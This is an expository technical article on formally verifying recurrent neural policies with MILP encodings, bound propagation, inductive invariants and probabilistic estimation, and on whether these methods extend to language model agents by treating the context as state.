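# Verifying Language Model Agents as Recurrent State Machines

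## The verification question, and the parts of a language model agent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as it should. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Researchers now attempt the same for neural networks, and some of that work deals with recurrent policies. A recurrent policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and a memory and returns an action and a new memory. For example, it might steer a simulated vehicle by choosing a small push at each step.

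A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the commands in the model's output, and adds the results to the text the model receives on the next call. Like a recurrent policy, it takes many steps and passes information from each step to the next, in this case as text. How much of the proof method for recurrent policies also works for language model agents depends on how similar the two are.

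### What a proof has to cover

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly, so Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove that a deep learning system is fully correct. But an engineer can state narrower properties exactly, such as that a factory robot never exceeds a speed limit, or that a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft right when another one approaches from the left.

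*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines the verification problem for systems that act over time. A transition rule takes the environment's state and the agent's action and returns the set of states that may come next. It returns a set because the environment is uncertain (a gust of wind may or may not come), and a proof has to cover every state in that set. A property φ holds of the system S, written S ⊨ φ, if φ holds on every path that begins in an initial state. The verification question is whether the property holds for every starting state and every allowed input.

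A system's state is everything that, together with the next input, determines what the system can do next. For a recurrent policy running in its environment, that is the environment's state plus the policy's memory. Identifying everything that belongs to the state takes more care for a language model agent. A trace is the sequence of tokens, actions and observations that one run produces.

Testing answers a weaker question, because a tester sees only the traces produced by the inputs they try. Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. The problem is worse for language, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a command result only ten tokens long can take 10⁵⁰ values.

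Dijkstra also pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program works is at most pᴺ. Something similar happens to an agent over a long run. If each step independently has a 0.999 probability of being safe, a run of 500 steps is safe throughout only about 61% of the time, but a tester who tried a few hundred single steps could easily see no failures.

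### Safety, reachability, and the number of steps

Suppose an agent may read customer data only after it has logged in. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies on specifying and verifying such agents, use a rule of this sort as their first example of temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time:

□(¬auth → ¬access)

The box means "now and at every later step", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore forbids access in any state where the agent has not authenticated. This is a safety property, which requires that the system never enter a bad state. A single finite trace that reaches a bad state refutes it. In contrast, no finite trace can refute "the agent eventually finishes", because the agent might still finish later.

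A reachability property states that the system can reach a given state. In the branching-time version of the logic, EF(access ∧ ¬auth) means that on some run, the agent at some point has access without having authenticated. The safety property above holds exactly when this reachability property fails, so a tool that decides one also decides the other. Most verifiers work by searching for a route to the bad state and proving that none exists.

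The box in the login rule has no time limit, which makes the property unbounded. The bounded version covers a fixed number of steps:

□≤20(¬auth → ¬access)

This requires the rule to hold now and for the next 20 steps. It abbreviates a long but finite formula. If φ is the rule and ○ means "at the next step", the full formula is φ ∧ ○φ ∧ ○○φ and so on, up to twenty circles. A deadline is also a bounded property. For example, ◇≤20 done, where ◇ means "at some point", requires the agent to finish within 20 steps.

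Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded properties are decidable for the systems they study, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The parts of these systems are all piecewise linear (made of straight pieces, as many common neural networks are). They also prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do this for every system and every formula, although a tool may still find proofs in particular cases. A bounded proof covers only the steps within its bound, so an agent that provably keeps the login rule for 20 steps may break it at step 21.

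### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property it is given. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats these as the most important distinctions between verification methods for safety. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

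*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, lets a solver return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Every method in the survey is sound, but several are not complete, usually for the sake of speed. For example, a verifier might be asked whether x − x can exceed ½ when x is between 0 and 1. If it keeps only a range for each quantity, it computes that x − x lies between −1 and 1 and has to answer "unknown", although the true value is always 0. Such a verifier takes little compute and can still be useful, because its "holds" is trustworthy. An unsound verifier is much harder to use in safety work, because its "holds" may be wrong.

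Soundness is always relative to a mathematical model of the system. The proofs concern a network in full-precision arithmetic, and the deployed network can behave differently because of how the computer rounds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this gap with constructions that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. The formula can also be wrong, in which case even a sound proof establishes the wrong property.

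Verification of agents is still limited. Dantas and colleagues found no study in their survey that combined soundness, completeness and the ability to handle large systems.

### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model receives it as a whole number, its index in a fixed vocabulary. The first part of the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position.

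A stack of layers then processes the vectors. The characteristic operation in each layer is attention, which lets each position use information from the positions before it. In the notation of Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), the layer computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for the current position and each earlier one. It scores position i by the product of q and kᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights pᵢ that add up to one. The layer then computes the weighted sum Σ pᵢvᵢ, in which an earlier token with a large weight has a large influence. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each position separately.

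From the vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: its estimate of what comes next. Software outside the network then chooses one token. It may take the likeliest ("greedy" choice) or draw at random according to the probabilities. One run of the model followed by one such choice is a decoding step. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If w is the input, this gives

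β₁ = next(w), β₂ = next(w, β₁), β₃ = next(w, β₁β₂), …

until the model produces a special token that marks the end. If that token never comes, Bollig leaves the output undefined. Models that work this way, taking their own earlier output as input, are called autoregressive.

Random choice complicates the verification question. Softmax never returns zero in exact arithmetic, so under plain sampling every token has some chance of coming next, and so does every finite string of tokens. The claim "no run ever produces this command" is then false for any command that the model could spell out. A verifier can avoid this by assuming greedy choice or a sampler that discards unlikely tokens. Another option is to ask how probable a bad run is. Dantas and colleagues describe a probabilistic temporal logic for this purpose, in which P≥p[φ] means that φ holds with probability at least p.

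### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The agent is the program around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer.

The program first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools (such as a shell for running commands), a description of the working directory, and the user's request. Suppose the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model might output some reasoning followed by a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the file. The program runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call.

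Two details of Codex's design matter for verification. First, its requests are stateless, in Bolin's term, because Codex sends the whole conversation every time and does not rely on the server to remember earlier requests. Second, while the loop runs normally, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model's context is the tokens it receives when it computes the next token, and in this design the context links one model call to the next. Files on the disk also persist between calls, and tool calls can change them.

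But the context cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens the context can hold, counting both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust this window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it. The context manager is the rule that determines what enters the context at each step.

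Tool results bring in text from outside the agent, and a file or web page may contain anything somebody has put there. For an agent like this, "every allowed input" in the verification question therefore covers every text a tool might return and everything the user might type.

### Machines and complexity classes

Researchers describe what transformers can compute and how hard they are to verify by comparing them with a few standard machines and classes of problems.

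| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A machine with a fixed, finite set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and has no other memory |
| Turing machine | A finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can read and write; it can compute whatever any ordinary computer can |
| TC0 | Problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote of their inputs |
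| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length |
| NP | Problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but the solution may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time |
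| EXPSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory |

From TC0 down, each class in the table is contained in the one below it (for TC0, this holds if a simple rule generates the circuits). A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Verification is hard even for a single pass through a network with no memory or loops. Bollig presents a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces an output in another given region, when the network's only non-linear part is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. 3SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)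 equals 0 when all three variables are false and 1 otherwise, so a few neurons can evaluate a clause. Another expression, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½, equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 for every input rules out other values. The sum of k clauses can then reach k only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always answer such questions quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

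### Hidden state and context

Hosseini and colleagues write a recurrent policy as r(o, h) = (a, h′). The policy takes an observation o and a hidden state h, their name for the memory, and returns an action a and an updated hidden state h′. The agent loop fits the same form. Here o is the latest tool result and c is the context before it arrived. The model produces a tool call a, and the new context c′ is c followed by o and then a, until the context manager shortens it. The analogy to test is between a language model agent's context and a recurrent policy's hidden state.

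If the analogy with recurrent networks holds, established verification methods could be a starting point for agents. The most obvious is unrolling, which copies the network once for each time step so that no loop remains. But two differences already cast doubt on the analogy. A hidden state is a vector with a fixed number of entries, whereas the context c gets longer at every step. Albarghouthi also notes that a recurrent network processing a sentence goes round its loop once per word, so the number of copies is known in advance. The agent loop stops only when the model produces a message without a tool call, so the number of copies it would need isn't known beforehand.

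## How recurrent policies are verified

A recurrent policy r(o, h) = (a, h′), with memory h, forms a loop with its environment. When the environment is in state x, the policy receives an observation o(x), which may leave out part of x. Its action a then moves the environment to one of the states in τ(x, a), the set that the transition rule allows. Hosseini and colleagues write a full turn of the loop as one function:

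e(x, h) = (τ(x, a), h′), where (a, h′) = r(o(x), h)

A verifier has to reason about every state (x, h) that repeated use of e can produce from the starting states.

A recurrent policy runs in a closed loop, where each action affects what the policy observes next, so verifying it is harder than checking single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every individual step and still reach an unsafe state, because errors compound over a long run. Much of the research on recurrent networks concerns the easier open-loop case, in which the researcher fixes an input sequence in advance, allows a small disturbance at each step, and asks whether the network's final answer can change. Open-loop results are still relevant to policies, since a verifier has to bound the same network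 arithmetic in both cases, but they don't show which states the environment will reach under a policy.

### Unrolling

Before 2019 there was no method for verifying agents controlled by recurrent networks. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, provided one based on unrolling. Their policy is a plain recurrent neural network (RNN) made of ReLU units. With weight matrices W, U and V, and a memory that starts at zero, it computes

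hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), output = ReLU(V hₙ)

where xₜ is now the network's input at step t. For a sequence of three inputs, substituting each memory into the next gives

h₃ = ReLU(W ReLU(W ReLU(U x₁) + U x₂) + U x₃)

Unrolling a recurrent network over three inputs produces an ordinary layered network that takes all three at once and uses the same weights in every layer, so existing verifiers for ordinary networks can verify it. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every sequence of the chosen length.

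In a layered network, each layer receives values only from the layer before it, so x₃ has to pass through two layers before anything uses it. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions for this. In "input on start", the first layer multiplies every input by U, and later layers carry the products until they are needed. In "input on demand", the layers carry the raw inputs, and each layer multiplies only the input it needs by U. Both compute the same function, but they differ in size. In the experiment described below, an input is two numbers and its product with U is sixteen, so input on start carries eight times as many values for each waiting input.

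The next step translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real-valued and whole-number variables. The weighted sums in the network are already linear. For each ReLU, y = ReLU(x), the usual encoding adds a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ

Here M is an upper bound on |x|. The constraints force y = x when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0, so the encoding is exact. But each ReLU needs its own δ, so k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Solvers can usually skip most of these, but not in the worst case.

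To check that a condition C holds after k steps, the procedure starts with constraints that describe the initial states. For each step, it adds constraints for the observation, the unrolled policy and the environment's move. Finally, it adds the negation of C and runs the solver. If the constraints have no solution, C holds on every path; otherwise, any solution is a concrete run that violates C. The method is therefore sound and complete for the chosen number of steps.

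Akintunde and colleagues tested it on Pendulum, a standard simulated task in which an agent tries to keep a pendulum upright with small pushes. Their policy had 16 hidden units and could push with the same force in either direction. The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 radians to the right of vertical, possibly already moving further right. The property to verify was that the pendulum would be no more than ε to the left of vertical after n steps.

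For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the solver found a violation. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the policy pushed the same way three times in a row, tilting the pendulum 0.046 radians to the left, just past the limit of about 0.045. An engineer can use a counterexample like this to retrain the policy and then verify it again.

At one step, the MILP had 273 variables under either construction. At eight steps, it had 11,130 with input on start and 4,970 with input on demand. Both series exactly fit a cubic polynomial in the number of steps. The counts grow this way because the procedure recomputes the policy's memory from the full history for each action. It needs a network of length 1 for the first action, another of length 2 for the second, and so on, and each network carries its waiting inputs through its layers.

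The solver times were erratic. With ε = π/10 and input on start, the solver needed 2.6 seconds at four steps and 693 seconds at eight. Input on demand was faster in every run of four or more steps. For the same property, the solver time with input on demand rose to 32 seconds at seven steps, then fell to 0.7 seconds at eight, probably because a solver can stop as soon as it finds one violation but must rule out every possible violation to prove the property.

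### Keeping the memory as a variable

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the cubic growth by keeping the memory in their recursive MILP, which has variables for x and h at every step. The constraints for step t require only that its pair (x, h) follow from the pair at step t − 1, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps. The encoding remains exact, but it still needs a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU at every step.

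They combine it with bound propagation through time, which takes much less computation. Bound propagation computes ranges that are certain to contain every value a network can take on a set of inputs. The version for recurrent policies begins with the lowest and highest starting value of each entry of x and h. It computes ranges that contain every value e can produce from these, then repeats this at each step, starting from the previous step's ranges. If every value in the final ranges satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the ranges may include values that never occur.

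Hosseini and colleagues give a small example of how this fails. Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1 at every step, and an output z that starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

Suppose the property is that z never exceeds 2. Bound propagation puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on z is then 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The method proves the property for the first two steps and returns "unknown" at the third.

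In fact z is always 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. If x₂ is smaller, then y₁ is 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is ever positive. The bounds fail for the same reason as in the x − x example: computing separate ranges for y₁ and y₂ ignores their dependence on the same inputs. The resulting error would be one unit in a single pass through a network, but the recurrence adds another unit at every step.

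The recursive MILP proves the property at step three because it keeps the equations that link y₁ and y₂. The bounds still help, through a technique called adaptive splitting. Whenever they show that the input to a ReLU can't change sign, the verifier can replace that ReLU with its input or with zero before the solver starts. In this example, they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second line simplifies to y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and no longer needs a 0-or-1 variable. This removes one of the three ReLUs at each step.

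Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft tries to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The table gives the time in seconds needed to decide whether the craft's tilt is certain to be below π/30 at a given step. The middle column gives times for the recursive MILP without bounds, which Hosseini and Lomuscio published in 2023.

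| Step | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the memory as a variable, which cut the time at step 5 from well over two hours to 78 seconds. Adding the bounds and splitting reduced it to 50 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues report that these additions made verification around ten times faster for larger numbers of steps, but the speedup they measured at step 10 was 3.5 to 4 times, depending on the tilt limit. Bound propagation on its own settled only the first three steps at this limit.

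The combined method's running time still rises steeply, from 50 seconds at step 5 to 396 at step 10. In a separate test with two or four agents, each controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of eight units, verification time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

### When bounds grow faster than the system

The growing error in the z example is a general problem for recurrent networks. The two main responses are to use more computation to tighten the bounds and to look for shapes that fit the network's dynamics better than separate ranges do.

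Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, take the first approach in the open-loop case. Their verifier finds units whose input range includes zero, where approximations of a ReLU are loosest. It splits the range at zero, so a range of −0.04 to 0.09 becomes one case from −0.04 to 0 and another from 0 to 0.09. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, and the network is robust if both cases pass. In their illustration, the correct class scores at least 0.18 before the split, but a rival class could score up to 0.21, so the proof fails. After the split, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds.

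Every split doubles the number of cases, so the verifier can make only a few. Lin and Hong split units that strongly influence the output, starting with earlier time steps, because an early error passes through every later step. With a fixed number of splits, this helps less as sequences get longer, because each added step leaves more of the error in place. In tests on images turned into sequences, using a network with 128 ReLU units, splitting recovered 25 of 50 proofs that had failed without it at 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps.

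Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study how well the shape of the bounds matches the recurrence. They work mainly with state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose new memory is a linear function of the old one. Mamba, a well-known example, processes text with a memory of fixed size. In one of their constructions, the memory is a pair of numbers. At every step, the network rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15 percent and adds a small input of size at most ε. The true memory never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But separate ranges for the two numbers always describe an upright rectangle, and a rotated square only fits inside a larger upright square, so the computed ranges grow by a factor of 1.2 per step even though the system is contracting. After 20 steps they extend to about 93ε, and they keep growing without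 limit.

A disk fits the same system much better, because rotating a disk doesn't change it. Xie and Alanwar tested this on two small trained models with rotating memories. With ordinary ranges, the bounds grew too large for the computer to represent on almost every document after 1,024 tokens of other text. With disks, the method still certified 89 and 93.5 percent of documents in the limit of infinitely long preceding text. The disturbances were only about 10⁻⁸ per input value, so the results are evidence about how the bounds behave and don't show that the models resist realistic attacks.

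Separate ranges work well when each memory entry only shrinks and never mixes with the others, as in Mamba. They work badly on LSTMs and GRUs, two common recurrent designs in which learned gates control what the memory keeps. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest disturbance of a single input for which the bounds could prove that the output was unchanged. For an input 16 steps before the end, this was at most 0.012 percent of its value for the input adjacent to the end. At 128 steps or more, the bounds could not prove the output unchanged for a disturbance of any size. A policy's architecture can therefore determine whether a verifier that needs little compute is usable.

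### Proofs without a time limit

None of the methods so far can show that a pole will stay balanced forever, and Hosseini and colleagues' undecidability theorem rules out any general solution. Their proof uses the known result that an RNN can simulate any Turing machine. They choose an environment whose next state is the agent's last action, and a policy that observes this state in full. If a verifier could always decide whether some action will eventually exceed a given number, it could also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

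The simulation needs memory entries of unlimited precision. On a real computer, each entry has a fixed number of bits, so if the environment is also finite, the question is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because a memory of sixteen 32-bit numbers already has 2⁵¹² possible values.

A bounded search can still settle particular cases. It can refute "the pole always stays balanced" by finding a run in which the pole falls. It can also prove "the pendulum eventually reaches the top" by showing that every run gets there within, say, 20 steps. It can't prove the first claim or refute the second.

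Lasso search can refute an "eventually" property. A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. If the desired condition never holds along such a run, the run is a counterexample to the property. Both the environment state x and the policy's memory h have to return to their earlier values, since the policy might act differently in the same environment state with a different memory. The search also needs an exact encoding, such as the recursive MILP, because approximate bounds could allow a return that can't happen.

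The algorithm as printed by Hosseini and colleagues has a flaw. It reports a lasso whenever the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set reachable at an earlier step, but with several starting states, an overlap doesn't prove that a lasso exists. For example, a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by one at each step can have the value 1 both at the start and after one step. The sets overlap, yet the counter never repeats a value and will certainly reach 5. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice. This requirement is easy to add to a recursive MILP, where each solution describes a single run, but the "violated" verdicts are reliable only if the software enforces it.

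To prove an "always" property, a verifier needs an inductive invariant, which is a set I of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave (e(I) ⊆ I). If every state in I satisfies the property, the property always holds. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first begins with the starting states and adds everything reachable in one step, then two, until another step adds nothing. The second begins with all conceivable states and applies e repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property. This second method only covers the system after that many steps, so the earlier steps need a separate check.

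The following table shows what each method can settle. "Yes" means that it succeeds in some cases. In others it ends without an answer.

| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inductive invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An invariant can refute an "eventually" property by proving that its opposite always holds.

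Hosseini and colleagues tried the invariant search on Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They checked whether the pole's angle stays within ε and the cart stays within one unit of the centre forever. They trained three policies and allowed the search up to nine steps. For the policy with 16 recurrent units, the verifier showed that the property fails for every ε they tried, taking under three seconds each time. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, it proved within 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced indefinitely.

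The policy with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. The verifier found an invariant for the strictest angle limit, ε = π/40, in 41 seconds. For π/30 and π/10 it exceeded the 10,000-second timeout, even though a pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within the wider limits. So whether the search succeeds seems to depend heavily on the details of each query.

In the Pendulum experiments, lasso search checked whether a policy eventually brings the pendulum close to upright. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases. For the largest policy, which had only two layers of ten units, three of the four runs exceeded the time limit.

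### Invariants as a replacement for unrolling

Even when a time limit is acceptable, an invariant can make a proof cheaper. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use one to avoid copying the network. Their running example has a single memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network receives an input x between −3 and 3 and computes

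v = ReLU(m + x)

The value v is both the output and the memory for the next step. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps.

Jacoby and colleagues keep one copy of the network, instead of the five that unrolling would make, and let it represent an arbitrary step t between 1 and 5. They turn m into an ordinary input and require it to satisfy m ≤ 3(t − 1). At step 5, m is then at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the answer is no. They prove the bound on m by induction. It holds at t = 1, where m is 0. If it holds at step t, then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound required for the next step. A standard verifier for ordinary networks can check both the induction step and the final property.

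The software has to find the factor 3 by itself. For a single memory value, it can use binary search, loosening the bound if the induction fails and tightening it if the induction succeeds but the property doesn't follow. With several memory values, changing the bound on one can invalidate the proofs for the others, so Jacoby and colleagues use a MILP to choose all the factors in a layer together.

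On a small network for recognising speakers, their tool handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. They then ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks, of roughly 220 neurons each, over 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved 67 percent of the properties and could not settle the rest. Success depended heavily on memory size. For the network with eight memory units in its recurrent layer, the tool proved all 25 properties at two steps, 5 at three steps, and only 2 at each step count from four on.

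This happens because the bounds on the memory grow in proportion to t, while the real values usually level off. A bound such as 3(t − 1) also can't support a proof that covers all time steps, since it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. In these experiments, the method verified long horizons with little computation, but the user still had to choose a horizon.

For some networks, a simple formula gives a fixed bound. Suppose a memory entry follows h ← ah + u, where a is 0.9 and u lies between −1 and 1. If h is between −10 and 10, the next value is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 in size, so the entry never leaves that range. Xie and Alanwar extend this reasoning to networks with several layers whose coefficients depend on the input, including Mamba. The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on the input's length. One of their certificates covers a document preceded by any number of copies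 of a given text, even if every copy contains different small changes.

For models trained in the ordinary way, this certificate covered at most 0.5 percent of documents. When the certificate was included in training, a two-layer model built on a simplified GRU classified film reviews with 83.7 percent accuracy, and the certificate covered 72.2 percent of documents when the changes were synonym substitutions. The same training was less successful with Mamba, where accuracy fell below 78 percent in two of three runs.

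Xie and Alanwar also show that checking a model over a limited number of steps can be misleading. In Mamba and the simplified GRU, an entry that decays slowly also takes in new input slowly. For example, suppose an entry h is updated by h ← 0.9999h + 0.0001u, where u is between −1 and 1 and h starts at 0. After 512 steps, h can be no larger than about 0.05, but with unlimited input it can get arbitrarily close to 1. In a robustness test on 512-token documents, this entry would therefore have at most about a twentieth of the influence it could eventually have. Xie and Alanwar trained models for robustness on documents of that length and found that slow entries of this kind caused most of the failures on unlimited input.

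### Estimating how often a policy fails

Bounds on the memory also allow any combination of values within the ranges, including combinations that no history of observations and actions could produce. A verifier may then report a failure that can't occur. This weakness matters especially for policies. Marzari and colleagues consider it a central open problem for recurrent policies, because no practical test can determine exactly which memories are possible.

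Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact test with a learned one. They fix a situation, such as an obstacle directly ahead, and ask what fraction of the policy's possible memories in that situation would lead to a bad action. They show that computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle like 3SAT.

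RNN-ProVe estimates how often a recurrent policy takes bad actions. It records which memories occur in which situations while the policy is training, and uses these records to train a classifier that separates possible memories from impossible ones. It then generates random memories, discards those the classifier rejects, and runs the policy on the rest. The estimate is the fraction of the resulting actions that are bad.

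A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples needed. To be within ε of the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The classifier's own error has to fit into the total as well. For an overall error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence, Marzari and Marchesini allow 1 point for the classifier's measured error rate, 2 for uncertainty about that rate and 2 for the sampling. This requires a little over 10,000 samples to test the classifier and the same number to test the policy.

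RNN-ProVe was tested on agents that cross a grid while avoiding obstacles and can observe only the neighbouring cells. On a 4 × 4 grid, with a memory of four numbers, a slower method based on bounds took 223 seconds and found that 1.44 percent of possible memories led to a collision. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42 percent in under a tenth of a second. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.9 percent, so most of the apparent failures came from memories that can't occur. On a 16 × 16 grid, with a memory of twelve numbers, the slower method exceeded its 45-minute limit, while RNN-ProVe took about as long as before. RNN-ProVe also handled teams of two agents with memories of up to 32 numbers.

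But an estimate can't replace a proof. On the largest grid the result was 0.79 percent with a possible error of 2.61 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 3.4 percent. Measuring very rare failures takes a great many samples, because the number needed grows with 1/ε². The estimate also gives every possible memory equal weight, whether it arises in most runs or almost never, so it isn't the probability of a failure in use. The classifier identifies possible memories based only on what happened in training, and it may wrongly reject one that first arises after deployment.

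### What the methods assume

The proofs and experiments above depend on five premises. RNN-ProVe can work without an explicit model of the environment, but its results are not certain.

1. The state has a fixed size. Bound propagation keeps one range for each entry of x and h, and an inductive invariant is a set of states with a fixed number of entries. A lasso requires the system to return to exactly the same x and h.

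2. Each step is piecewise linear. The MILP encodings are exact only if the policy, the observation function and the environment all consist of straight pieces. Smooth functions need approximations, which loosen the result or change the system under study. Marzari and colleagues note that the attention and softmax operations in transformers break this premise.

3. The network is small. The largest policy in the closed-loop experiments had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the worst-case cost of an exact proof is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

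4. Someone has a model of the environment. The verifier needs the transition rule τ in the form of constraints. For Pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues approximated the physics with a second ReLU network, and Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their simulations with straight pieces. Their proofs apply to these approximations. To extend them to the original simulation, one would also have to bound the difference between the two.

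5. The horizon is short. The exact closed-loop proofs for Lunar Lander stopped at ten steps. The Cart Pole proofs have no time limit, but they were possible only because the search found an invariant within a few steps.

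## What serves as the state of a language model agent

Every method for recurrent policies starts by listing what makes up the system's state. For a recurrent policy, these are the environment's state x and the memory h. A language model agent has more candidates, including the tokens in the context, the numbers that the attention layers store, the random seed, the context manager's internal data, and the files and tools. An item belongs on the list if two runs that agree on everything else could behave differently because of it, and it is redundant if the other items determine it.

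### The tokens and the attention cache

A model's weights stay the same throughout a run, so in exact arithmetic the tokens in the context determine the probabilities for the next token. The software that runs the model also caches the key and value vectors of every earlier token, because attention needs them and recomputing them at each decoding step would be slow. *ResidualKV* (2026), a paper on compressing this cache, describes how each decoding step appends the new token's keys and values, so that the cache grows linearly with the text.

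The tokens determine the contents of the cache, although the cache resembles a hidden state because it is a large array of numbers passed from one step to the next. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the vector that the model computes there depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Fixed matrices then turn these vectors into the keys and values that the cache stores. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the cache and recomputed its contents from scratch. With greedy decoding, every model in the experiment produced exactly the same tokens as it had with the cache.

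The tokens can also be recovered from the cache. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal vectors, and gives an algorithm that recovers the prompt from them. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "ab". The algorithm computes the first position's vector for each of the three tokens and finds that the one for "a" matches the given vector. It then does the same at the second position for "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" matches. The tokens and the cache therefore carry the same information, but the tokens are much more compact. On Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, while 17 bits are enough to number every token in a vocabulary of 100,000.

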